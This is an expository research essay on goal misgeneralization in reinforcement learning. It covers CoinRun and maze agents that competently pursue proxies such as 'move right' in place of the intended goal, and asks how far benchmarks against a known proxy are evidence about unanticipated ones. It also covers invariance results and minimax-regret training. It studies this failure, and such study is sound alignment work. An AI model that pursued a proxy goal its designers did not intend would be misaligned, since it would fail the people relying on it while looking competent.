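# Why benchmarks for fixing goal misgeneralization presuppose knowing the intended goal

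## What goal misgeneralization is and how a fix for it is tested

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained machine learning system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The intended goal is what the designers want the system to pursue, both in training and in new situations. The system instead pursues a proxy goal, or proxy, which calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not everywhere. People may not notice the problem during training, because a system with either goal earns about the same score.

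Researchers have mostly studied goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent acts in an environment, often a video game, and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations and traced public discussion of related worries back to at least 2016. They took the name from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper that extended the idea to learning systems of any kind.

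A mitigation is a change to training, data or supervision meant to make the system learn the intended goal. Researchers have proposed many mitigations, and they usually score them in environments built to distinguish the intended goal from one unwanted goal they already know about. How much such a score can show depends on what the experimenters knew beforehand and when they used that knowledge.

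### Competence without the right goal

Suppose designers train an agent to maximize a reward R and then deploy it in an environment that differs from training. Langosco and colleagues say the agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of R because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimize some other reward R′. To test whether the agent acts capably, they compare two explanations of its path τ. The first treats it as pursuing some goal from a list, and the second treats it as a device with a fixed table of responses to what it observes. If the path is more probable on average under the first explanation, $p_{agt}(\tau) > p_{dev}(\tau)$, and the reward R is low, the policy counts as a case of goal misgeneralization.

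They tested this on a small grid. A path that led reliably to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route had a probability of about 0.07. They acknowledge that the computation becomes intractable in large environments, so in practice researchers judge whether an agent is goal-directed by watching it.

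Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, which roughly means that a little further tuning would enable it to do so. An agent that could not recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place might meet Langosco and colleagues' definition but not this additional requirement.

The paper's running example shows the difference between a loss of competence and goal misgeneralization. An agent in a three-dimensional world has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start, and in training an expert partner often leads the way. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of competence. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still moved smoothly around the obstacles, but it followed the anti-expert and collected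 so many penalties that it did far worse than a random policy would have.

In goal misgeneralization, the system scores poorly even though the reward was correct throughout. This distinguishes it from specification gaming, where a system scores well on a reward that its designers wrote badly.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the player's character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. A generator lays out the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen, and put the coin at the far right. A later version, described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), kept the coin there while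 varying the number and type of platform sections, the location of the crates, and the location and type of the obstacles.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. The trained agent made its way competently to the end of the level. Then they built test levels in which the coin lay at a random reachable spot. The agent still coped with the levels, generally ignored the coin, and ran on to the end. Its skill had carried over. (For contrast, Langosco and colleagues illustrated a loss of skill in their conference slides by corrupting the contrast of the image that a CoinRun agent receives.)

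An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so a raw count of coins is misleading. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the company Aligned AI, repeats the experiment. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a policy that ignored the coin and picked at random among right, right-and-up and right-and-down got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues plausibly attribute the 3.63-point difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also show the agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it.

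Shah and colleagues ran the check another way by making the coin invisible, and their agent earned nearly the same reward as before. Langosco and colleagues had computed a similar baseline and found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than the baseline, so those agents may not have been entirely indifferent to the coin.

The experiment's best-known result is that the failure became far rarer when Langosco and colleagues trained new agents with the coin at a random position, as in the test, in just 2% of the training levels. Larger shares helped more. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, describe the 2% as preventing the failure in this game, and add that Langosco and colleagues did not try smaller non-zero shares. In some of the mazes used in the 2025 paper, the share had to be about 10%. Shah and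 colleagues got a comparable improvement by widening the range of coin positions in training. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went after coins anywhere in the level.

Moving the coin in just two per cent of training levels had a large effect, but someone had to know that the coin's position, in particular, needed to vary.

### The parts of a benchmark

Every benchmark of this type requires experimenters to state an intended goal and a proxy goal. They must also supply training environments in which the two goals call for the same or nearly the same behaviour, and test environments in which they call for different behaviour. The published examples fit this pattern closely.

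| Benchmark | Intended goal | Stated proxy | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Reach the coin | Move right | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin at a random spot |
| Maze (Langosco and colleagues) | Reach the cheese | Go to the upper right corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese at a random spot |
| Keys and Chests (Langosco and colleagues) | Open chests | Collect keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests |
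| Monster Gridworld (Shah and colleagues) | Collect apples and avoid monsters | Collect apples and shields | Episodes of 25 steps, with monsters almost always about | Episodes of 200 steps, with the monsters often gone after the first 25 |

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) still uses this method to test for misgeneralization. It keeps the goal in the top right corner and the lava in a fixed position throughout training, then places the goal at random and moves the lava for the test.

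*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the same arrangement abstractly in a proof. Suppose two goals, U and Ũ, have exactly the same best policies in every training environment, but in at least one other environment every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly by U. If a training process can return any robustly capable agent that does best by U in the training environments, then it can return one that misgeneralizes.

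Abdel Sadek and colleagues call that other environment a distinguishing level, which is a situation where pursuing a given proxy gives a worse result as measured by the intended goal. A level with the coin on the left distinguishes coin-seeking from moving right, but whether it distinguishes coin-seeking from any other proxy has to be checked for each one.

The proxy is also hard to state. Langosco and colleagues treat their description of it as a hypothesis. "Move right" and "go to the end wall" fit the agent's behavior on the ordinary test levels equally well, so they built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall, as "move right" predicts. But they also found evidence of the other proxy in the same agent, because the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before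 the wall.

In another of their mazes, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time, which the paper describes as a preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* followed this up with more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. It concluded that the agents were detecting the goal through one specific colour channel of the image, and that retraining with only a different random seed could change the preference. So even when a proxy is known, meaning that the experimenters identified it before they built the test, they may have described it wrongly.

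Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, come close to doing without the stated proxy. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, then had each agent choose between the objects in all 276 pairings of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had trained on. The choices were surprisingly orderly. A single score per object, fitted on three quarters of the pairings, predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of the rest.

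For an agent trained only on red crosses, there is no right choice between a green ring and a black plus. Testing it on such pairs shows its preferences. To score a mitigation on this test, someone would have to specify which choices were intended.

### Where the experimenters' knowledge enters

The 2% result is the clearest example of a mitigation that relies on knowledge of the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues suspected that the agent was following position rather than the coin, so they varied the coin's position in training, using the same kind of level they would later test on. An experimenter with a different suspicion would have varied something else. Shah and colleagues recommend more diverse training data, but they note that designers have to anticipate all the relevant kinds of diversity before deployment.

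A mitigation can also depend on this knowledge less visibly. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues propose as a fix receives no reward in levels where the coin has moved, but it explores 50 such levels and learns from the images. In one version, a person then picks the right goal from two candidates. Choosing those 50 levels already required knowledge of the proxy, before the person picked a goal.

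Training seldom produces only one agent, so researchers also need model selection, which means choosing among trained models or settings by their score on validation data. In CoinRun, Shah and colleagues trained with 10 random seeds and, for each seed, kept the version of the network with the best mean reward in periodic evaluations over up to 500,000 updates. The choice of levels for such evaluations matters a great deal.

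If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the validation levels, an agent that seeks the coin and one that runs right get the same score, so selection cannot favour either. Moving some of the coins makes selection favour agents that seek the coin, and a method can then appear to fix the problem even though its training procedure makes no reference to the proxy. This is a practical concern because, in the colour and shape maze, training runs that differ only in their random seed can end up with different preferences. An improvement that a report credits to the method may therefore come from choosing the right run.

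The last step is the test. Experimenters always know the proxy at this stage, because they cannot build the test levels without it. People often call such a test held-out, which is accurate in the sense that nobody trained on those examples or environments, but its designers still knew what they were testing for.

Papers on mitigations can differ in where they rely on knowing the proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they do not assume prior knowledge of the proxy or of the levels that distinguish it from the intended goal, and their training method is meant to find such levels itself. But they evaluate the method on levels they built around proxies they had named, such as going to the corner where the cheese usually lies.

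### Knowing success and knowing where to look

Knowing what counts as success in a new situation is different from knowing which situations would expose the proxy. The objection that a benchmark for learning the intended goal is circular, because it works only for people who already know that goal, confuses the two.

The original version of CoinRun rewarded the agent for collecting the coin, which would have been the right reward wherever the coin stood. Anyone who saw the agent run past a coin would have recognized the mistake at once, but the game had no level in which that could happen.

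The maze with the gem and the red line is the reverse case. The experimenters knew exactly when colour and shape would point to different objects, but the training reward does not determine which the agent should follow. Langosco and colleagues therefore conclude only that if the agent was meant to collect lines, its choice of the gem is goal misgeneralization.

Even when a reward exists, it can take some work to know what counts as success. A reward is low only relative to some standard, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that the usual standard, the best achievable result, cannot separate a merely suboptimal outcome from a harmful one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly separate knowing which levels distinguish the goals from knowing what counts as success in those levels. They don't need to know the levels in advance,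 but they assume the reward is reliable in them once training reaches them. They acknowledge that in practice a reward function may be wrong in exactly these corner cases.

Any test requires some knowledge of success, since nobody can mark behaviour as wrong without an idea of what would have been right. Designers also need to know where to look for a failure, and they lack this knowledge by definition when the proxy is unanticipated, meaning that nobody had identified it when the fix and its test were designed. They might well recognize the failure if they saw it, but they have no particular reason to build the level that would reveal it.

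Suppose an agent trained with 2% of its coins moved now collects coins all over the level, and so passes the test for the proxy "move right". Its goal could still be to reach anything of the coin's colour, if no level so far has contained another object of that colour. Whatever turned the agent away from the first proxy may also have made others less likely, or the extra levels may have taught it only that position does not matter. The question is whether anyone can use the score to tell these two possibilities apart, and so whether a good score against a known proxy is any evidence about an unanticipated one.

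## What a passed test can and cannot rule out: the theoretical argument

A sceptic would be close to right to claim that a good score against a known proxy is informative about unanticipated proxies only so far as they resemble the tested one. But this claim depends on what "resemble" means, because two proxies can be alike in the way that matters for a test and have nothing obvious in common. The stronger claim, that the score is uninformative about proxies nobody anticipated, is false as a general rule.

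### Distinguishing levels, defined for a pair of goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat an environment as a collection of levels, where a level θ settles everything that can vary, such as where the walls of a maze stand and where the cheese lies. In level θ, a policy π has an expected return $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ under the goal R. This is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less. Let R be the intended goal and $\tilde R$ the proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

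$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A system that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing in such a level, so training there does nothing to discourage it.

A level is distinguishing by a margin c if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than c short of the best possible return under the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \not\subseteq \{\pi : V^{R}(\pi;\theta) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - c\}.$$

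Abdel Sadek and colleagues call these levels "possibly" distinguishing because one such policy is enough. If a maze has two equally short routes to a corner and only one of them passes the cheese, a mouse that wants the corner may take either, so its behavior may not reveal its goal. Moving the cheese doesn't produce a distinguishing level if the only route to the corner runs through the cheese, because the mouse picks it up on the way. With c = 0, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. With a larger margin, some levels are neither, because pursuing the proxy there loses some reward under the intended goal, but never more than c.

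The third definition describes the change from training to deployment. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and all the other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. In CoinRun, α was 0 at first, then about 0.02 when some training levels had the coin in a different place.

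All of this is relative to one pair of goals, R and $\tilde R$. Suppose a mouse has learned to find cheese that always lay on a dish in the top left corner (a combination of two mazes from the paper). It may be after the cheese, the corner or the dish. An experimenter who wants to find out can change the level in several ways, and in most mazes the results are these:

| Change to the level | Exposes a mouse that wants the corner | Exposes a mouse that wants the dish |
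|---|---|---|
| Cheese and dish move together | Yes | No |
| Dish moves, cheese stays in the corner | No | Yes |
| Cheese moves, dish stays in the corner | Yes | Yes |

The shares α and β also depend on which proxy is being considered. If the cheese and dish move together away from the corner in a tenth of the training levels, α is 0.1 for the corner and 0 for the dish. A researcher who reports "10% distinguishing levels" is therefore describing one proxy, in this case the corner.

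### Three goals that agree in training

The cheese (A) is the goal the designers intend, the corner (B) is a proxy they know about, and the dish (C) is a proxy nobody has noticed. The three always coincide in training. Suppose the trained model follows A with probability 0.2, B with probability 0.5 and C with probability 0.3.

The designers build a test that varies B and leaves C tied to A, as when the cheese and the dish move together. A model that follows A or C is certain to pass, and one that follows B is certain to fail. By Bayes' rule, a pass changes the probabilities to

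$$P(A \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.3} = 0.4, \qquad P(C \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.3}{0.2 + 0.3} = 0.6.$$

The pass doubles the probability of the intended goal, A, and lowers the probability of some wrong goal from 0.8 to 0.6. But it also doubles the probability of C. The odds between A and C are still 2 to 3, so the test provides no evidence about which of them the model follows. Designers who had never thought of C would have started with only A and B, at odds of 2 to 5, and the pass would have raised their probability for A from about 0.29 to 1.

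Now suppose the test moves the cheese and leaves the dish in the corner, so that C varies together with B. A model that follows C fails along with one that follows B, and a pass raises the probability of A to 1. Designers who wanted only to separate the cheese from the corner could have built these levels without thinking of the dish.

Real cases will often lie in between. If a model that follows C passes with probability q, then

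$$P(A \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.3q},$$

which is about 0.57 when q is 0.5 and about 0.87 when q is 0.1.

A test therefore covers every proxy whose link to the intended goal it breaks, whether or not anyone has named that proxy. This is why the strong claim fails. The weak claim becomes usable if we say that an unanticipated proxy resembles the tested one when the same test levels expose both. Whether the two look alike to a person matters little. Putting the coin at a random spot in CoinRun exposes an agent that learned "move right", and also one that learned "go to wherever the enemies run out", if enemies in training happened to thin out towards the end. It does not expose an agent that learned "go to anything of the coin's colour".

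The calculation concerns one finished model, but a mitigation changes the probabilities before anyone runs the test. Suppose two mitigations each make it impossible for the model to follow B. The first moves all of B's 0.5 probability to A, so the model follows the intended goal with probability 0.7. The second moves it all to C, so that probability stays at 0.2. Both get a perfect score on a test that varies only B, so a researcher comparing them on that test would rate them equal.

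### Why the training data cannot settle the matter

If A and C agree in every training example, even a cleverer learner can't use the training data to separate them. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that a learner may be unable to separate them even when they sometimes disagree in that data.

Lin and colleagues study invariant learning, which tries to make a classifier rely on features whose relation to the correct label stays the same across environments, such as different hospitals or different years. In their setting, these invariant features are the direct causes of the label, and every other feature is spurious. Standard methods require a record of which environment each example came from. Lin and colleagues ask what happens when someone has pooled data from several environments and lost that record.

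They answer with two ways of generating the same data. There are two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, a label, and two equally large environments.

| | Process 1 | Process 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature that causes the label | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
| How often $X_1$ matches the label in each environment | 75%, 75% | 80%, 70% |
| How often $X_2$ matches the label in each environment | 80%, 90% | 85%, 85% |

Anyone who can see the two environments separately can find the feature that holds steady, but the pooled data is the same under either process. In it, $X_1$ matches the label 75% of the time and $X_2$ matches it 85% of the time. Both features match in 63.75% of examples, only $X_1$ in 11.25%, only $X_2$ in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Lin and colleagues' first theorem shows more generally that, for pooled data of this kind, there is always another process that would have produced the same distribution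 but has different invariant features.

They also tried it on images of handwritten digits in two colours. In one dataset, the digit's shape was the invariant feature and its colour was spurious. In the other, the roles were reversed. At test time, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. EIIL, a method that infers the environments, scored 67.2% when shape was the invariant feature and 17.8% when colour was. Ordinary training scored 14.5% and 80.1%, and a method given the true environments scored 66.4% and 84.7%.

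EIIL's score on the first dataset depends on a built-in preference that happens to suit that dataset. The score is slightly higher than that of the method given the extra information, so on this dataset alone EIIL looks like a solution. Lin and colleagues think such preferences explain why methods without environment labels have done well on the problems chosen to test them, and they ask researchers to state these preferences openly.

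Their impossibility result assumes a learner that sees only pooled inputs and labels and has no further assumptions to draw on. It doesn't imply that a real network will pick the wrong feature, only that the data do not decide. Their own method, ZIN, adds side information Z, such as the time or place of a photograph, and uses it to split the data into groups. They show that this identifies the invariant features only if two conditions hold. Grouping by Z must tell the learner nothing more about the label once it knows the invariant features. And for every spurious feature, some grouping must make that feature's relation to the label change. (The proofs also need assumptions about the learner and the features, for instance that every feature carries some information of its own, and they do not extend to general nonlinear feature extractors.)

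The A, B, C example illustrates the condition on spurious features. If no available grouping of the data weakens the correlation between C and the label, C looks invariant. Nobody needs to know which feature C is, but its correlation with the label has to vary somewhere in the data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly assume that, in reinforcement learning, designers can train on distinguishing levels once they find them. They concede that other assumptions may be necessary if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing.

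An experiment with photographs of faces shows that a method can reduce reliance on a shortcut without labels for it. The task was to recognize smiling in data where smiling was correlated with gender. Lin and colleagues withheld the gender annotations from ZIN and gave it other attributes, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.62% with one attribute, about the same as with ordinary training, but rose to 63.47% with four and 67.27% with seven. A method given environments based on gender reached 75.03%. Presumably some of the added attributes were correlated with gender closely enough to partly substitute for it. The experimenters knew that gender was the shortcut and chose the test accordingly.

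Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove something more sweeping about a different task, that of working out what a person wants from what the person does. A player who runs past a coin may not want it, or may want it and have failed to notice it. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour, so that p(R) = π. They assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy perfectly, and knows nothing about the planner. Any reward function whatever is then compatible with the behaviour. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that produces π no matter what the reward is. An observer who wants to act on the person's behalf is badly placed, since for any policy it adopts, there is some reward function by which its regret is at least half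 of the worst possible. (Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable return.)

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves that way. Another is that the person is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what they do. They also find that if a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, their exact opposites fit it too, with almost the same complexity. These results assume a programming language in which a few basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, and support this with informal arguments.

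Splitting the data by environment removes the ambiguity in Lin and colleagues' example, but not the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's, which remains even after observation in every possible situation. That ambiguity matters less for testing a mitigation than it might seem, because designers who could observe a system in every situation could check whether they approved of its behaviour without working out its goal. They would first have to decide what to approve of, though, and records of human behaviour cannot supply the intended goal without what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

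### Severe tests and rivals nobody thought of

The A, B, C example used a probability for C, but designers cannot assign a probability to something they have never considered. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) proposes a way to judge tests without such probabilities. She holds that data support a hypothesis H only if H agrees with the data and, with high probability, H "would not have passed the test so well, were H false". A hypothesis that meets both conditions has passed a severe test.

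Whether a test is severe depends on the claim being tested. When a model passes a test that varies only B, the claim "this model does not follow B" passes severely, because a model that followed B would have failed. The claim "this model follows the intended goal" does not pass severely, because a model that follows C would have passed with certainty. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, uses the term "bad evidence, no test" for agreement that a method was practically guaranteed to find whether or not the claim was true, and the term fits the score when it is used as evidence against C.

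Mayo also warns against treating a hypothesis as supported because it beats one rival when other rivals remain, which she calls the fallacy of non-exhaustive contrastivism. In an example she borrows from the critics she is answering, someone compares the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white with the hypothesis that all swans are black. A single white swan refutes the all-black hypothesis and so favours 90% as strongly as any evidence could. But if only 30% of the observed swans were white, the comparison would still favour 90%, even though 30% would be a far better estimate. A benchmark that compares one intended goal with one stated proxy can lead to the same mistake.

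Averaging over all the ways a claim could be false can hide an alternative that the test cannot detect. In the example, the chance that a model with some wrong goal passes is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, which makes the test look moderately demanding, even though a model following C cannot fail. Uchii, in *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity*, constructs a similar case with chances of success of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, which average to 0.5, the same chance as under the hypothesis being tested. He argues that Mayo must require severity against each alternative separately, and that anyone who applies her standard must therefore know all the alternatives in advance. If he is right, nobody can ever say that a test was severe against unanticipated proxies, which considerably strengthens the sceptic's case.

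Roberts (2013), in *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, points out that general relativity agrees with Newton's theory of gravitation, to within the measurement error of the time, on every test that Newton's theory passed. By Mayo's standard none of those tests was severe, even though nobody had yet thought of general relativity. Roberts then shows how to construct such a rival for any theory that physicists have tested only in one region of space and time, by adding a field that is too weak to have an effect there but is strong elsewhere. The rival theory fits all the results so far and departs from the original outside the region. A proxy that agrees with the intended goal in all the training and test levels, and nowhere else, is constructed in the same way.

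But the same recipe could be used to dismiss any test result. Mayo (2021) objects to a similar argument from the philosopher Alan Chalmers on the grounds that anyone can say of any hypothesis, however well tested, that the results only look as if it were true. By that rule, she says, "No true hypothesis could be corroborated!" The mere possibility of some proxy C is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a score. A critic should be able to point to something that always coincided with the intended goal during the test, such as the colour of the coin.

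Uchii's demand for a complete list is also too strict, as a case he discusses shows. Around 1910 the physicist Jean Perrin studied Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, and needed to exclude causes outside the liquid. Uchii quotes Mayo, who argues that Perrin could do this without listing them. Any external cause, such as air currents or vibrations, would have moved neighbouring particles in roughly the same direction, but they moved independently. Uchii replies that nobody could know the full range of systematic causes in advance, and that earlier experiments had already persuaded Perrin. He is right that the argument applies only to causes that would push neighbours alike, but within that class it excludes even causes nobody had named. Placing a coin at random likewise excludes proxies based on position, including ones nobody has named.

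Mayo's broader answer to the problem of rivals no one has thought of is to test a large theory piece by piece, ruling out one specific error at a time. Roberts reports that the philosopher Larry Laudan dismissed this as "balkanization" and an evasive change of subject, because the question was whether there is evidence for the whole theory. A piecemeal result is still useful for mitigations, since an agent that no longer follows position is better than one that does. Laudan's complaint applies when a researcher stops an agent from following one proxy and calls that a fix for goal misgeneralization.

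What a researcher can conclude from a test depends on what else they are willing to assume. Roberts takes the eclipse expeditions of 1919, which measured how much the sun bends starlight, and lists six hypotheses that people might say they tested. The weakest is that certain stars shifted on the photographic plates by about 1.75 arcseconds, and the strongest is general relativity itself. Each stronger hypothesis needs further assumptions, such as that no dust cloud bent the light on its way to Earth, or that nothing unusual was happening inside the sun that day. A CoinRun score supports a similar series of claims: that the agent collected the coin in these test levels, that it would do so in other levels from the same generator, that it is not aiming for a position in the level, and that its goal is to collect coins. The score comes close to establishing the claim about other levels, but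 concluding that the agent's goal is to collect coins requires assuming that nothing else was correlated with the coin.

Mayo expects a tester to report what the test has probed poorly as well as what it has probed well. Researchers could do this for a benchmark without discovering new proxies. They would only have to list the features that stayed constant across the test levels or varied with the intended goal.

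### Planting a signal to check an instrument

Experimenters can also use a benchmark to check a mitigation. They plant a proxy they understand, apply the method, and see whether it works. Physicists check detectors in much the same way, and a long dispute about gravitational waves centered on how much such a check can prove.

From the 1960s the physicist Joseph Weber tried to detect gravitational waves with large metal bars that were supposed to resonate when a wave passed. He reported signals, but other groups found none. The sociologist Harry Collins began fieldwork among these physicists in 1972, and he recalls in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2016) that the episode led him to what he later called the experimenters' regress. To know whether a detector is good, physicists have to know whether it gives the right result, which depends on whether there are waves to detect,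 and finding that out takes a good detector. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) summarizes the dispute between Collins and the philosopher and historian of physics Allan Franklin. Collins holds that calibration alone cannot validate the results, and that agreement from outside the experimental procedures has to break the circle. Franklin replies that calibration is a reasonable strategy which physicists use to validate their results independently of how they interpret them.

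Here calibration meant jolting the bars with electrostatic pulses of known size and checking that the apparatus registered them. Collins replies that this did not have to end the argument, because one could dispute whether an electrostatic pulse is a fair substitute for a gravitational wave. He thinks Weber could have held out longer had he refused to accept the value of the calibration. Even moving heavy objects near the bar, which uses gravity itself, would have left room for dispute, since the pull of a nearby mass is not a wave from a distant source. Collins denies that he ever called Weber's critics irrational. The physicists nevertheless reached agreement, and by 1975, according to Nautilus, they had concluded that Weber's claim was unsubstantiated.

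Collins is right that a planted signal proves nothing by itself about signals of another kind, but Franklin is also right that there can be good reasons to accept the substitute. For mitigations, the question is how good those reasons are. A physicist who defends an electrostatic pulse can appeal to a theory of what a gravitational wave would do to a metal bar. Researchers have no comparable theory of which proxies a network will learn, so they have much weaker grounds for expecting a mitigation that works against "move right" to work against a proxy nobody has seen. A failed test is easier to interpret. If a method is supposed to work against proxies in general but cannot remove an obvious one that its designers planted, the failure casts serious doubt on the general claim.

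In the A, B, C example, a test of one model covered C only if the test levels exposed it. But a test of a method can be evidence about C even when C never varies, provided that the method would deal with B and C by the same mechanism. For example, a method that discouraged a network from relying on whatever feature it learns first might stop it from relying on either B or C, if both are easy to learn.

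How strongly a pass suggests that a method works against proxies in general depends on what its designers knew. Suppose a researcher thinks the method is equally likely to work against proxies in general or only against those its designers prepared it for. If the designers developed it on levels that vary proxy B, it will pass the test for B in either case, and the odds stay even. Suppose instead that the designers did not know about B, and that a general method would pass with probability 0.9 and a narrow one, through luck, with probability 0.3. A pass then raises the probability that the method is general from 0.5 to 0.75. Blind tests are meant to create these conditions by hiding the planted flaw from the people who apply the method. Even then, the 0.75 applies to another proxy, C, only if "proxies in general" includes proxies like C.

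## Experiments in mazes: training on the situations where the agent does worst

A method for fixing goal misgeneralization gives better evidence about unanticipated proxies if nobody has to specify which proxy to work against. Moving the coin in CoinRun worked because someone suspected that its position mattered. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a method that comes close to working without such a guess. It searches for the levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved, and trains the agent on those. An agent that pursues a proxy falls short in the levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, so in principle the search should find those levels whatever the proxy is.

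They prove that an idealized version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization, and they test practical versions in three mazes. Within limits, the proof covers even proxies that nobody has thought of. The experiments support a narrower claim, partly because several parts of the set-up reflected the designers' knowledge of the proxy.

### Regret and the adversary

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average return over a fixed distribution of training levels, an objective that Abdel Sadek and colleagues call maximum expected value. If only one level in a thousand has the cheese away from the corner, a mouse can fail all of those levels and hardly lower its average return.

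Their alternative is based on regret, the amount by which a policy π falls short of the best possible return in a level θ:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Training then becomes a game between the agent and an adversary, which is a program that chooses levels. For any policy, the adversary picks the distribution of levels Λ on which the policy's average regret is highest. The agent looks for the policy whose highest regret is as low as possible:

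$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

This objective is called minimax expected regret. Suppose a mouse always runs to the top left corner. It has regret only on levels where the cheese is somewhere else. The adversary is rewarded for regret, so even without any information about the corner, it fills the training with those levels until the mouse learns to fetch the cheese.

An adversary that picks the levels where the agent earns least will favour unsolvable ones, where walls block the way to the cheese and every policy earns nothing. Regret is zero in those levels, since no policy could have done better, so selecting for high regret avoids them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on the lowest-return levels, unsolvable levels made up about 80% of the adversary's collection for most training distributions, compared with about 18% of the levels from the ordinary generator.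 The agents didn't learn to cope even with the ordinary levels.

Regret also doesn't distinguish a missed benefit from actual damage, the problem Marklund and colleagues raised. They propose calling an agent's performance harmful only if the result is worse than if nobody had deployed the agent. This distinction hardly matters in a maze, because the worst outcome is that the mouse doesn't get the cheese.

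### What the two theorems guarantee

Training never finds a perfect policy, so both of the paper's main theorems apply to any policy that comes within ε of the best value of the training objective. As in the formal definitions, α and β are the shares of distinguishing levels in training and deployment, and C is the margin by which a distinguishing level can penalize pursuit of the proxy.

Theorem 1 is about maximizing average return, with returns scaled from 0 to 1. If α ≤ ε, at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best possible return under the intended goal.

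Suppose that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, that the tolerance is 0.02, and that every level in deployment is distinguishing with C = 0.5. Consider a mouse that heads for the corner in every level and misses the cheese whenever it lies elsewhere. In 99% of the training levels it loses nothing. In the other 1% it loses at most 1, so its average shortfall is at most

$$0.01 \times 1 = 0.01.$$

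This is within the tolerance of 0.02, so training may settle on this mouse. In deployment, the mouse loses more than 0.5 in every level, and its average shortfall is therefore more than

$$1 \times 0.5 = 0.5.$$

A large enough share of distinguishing levels in training would rule this mouse out. It loses between 0.5 and 1 in each of them, so at a share of 4% its average shortfall in training must exceed 0.02. At 3% the shortfall could be between 0.015 and 0.03, so the mouse might not be ruled out.

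Theorem 2 is about minimax expected regret. Every policy within ε of the best value of that objective is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment, as measured by the intended goal. The proof is short:

1. The agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy could do the best thing in every level. Its regret would be zero everywhere, which means that the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero.
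2. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on whatever distribution the adversary picks.
3. The deployment distribution is one of those the adversary could have picked, so the policy's regret there is at most ε too.

With the same numbers as before, the mouse that runs to the corner is no longer acceptable. The adversary can train it entirely on distinguishing levels, where its regret is more than 0.5, far above the tolerance of 0.02. Any policy that meets the tolerance has a regret of at most 0.02 in deployment. The 1% share does not affect this result.

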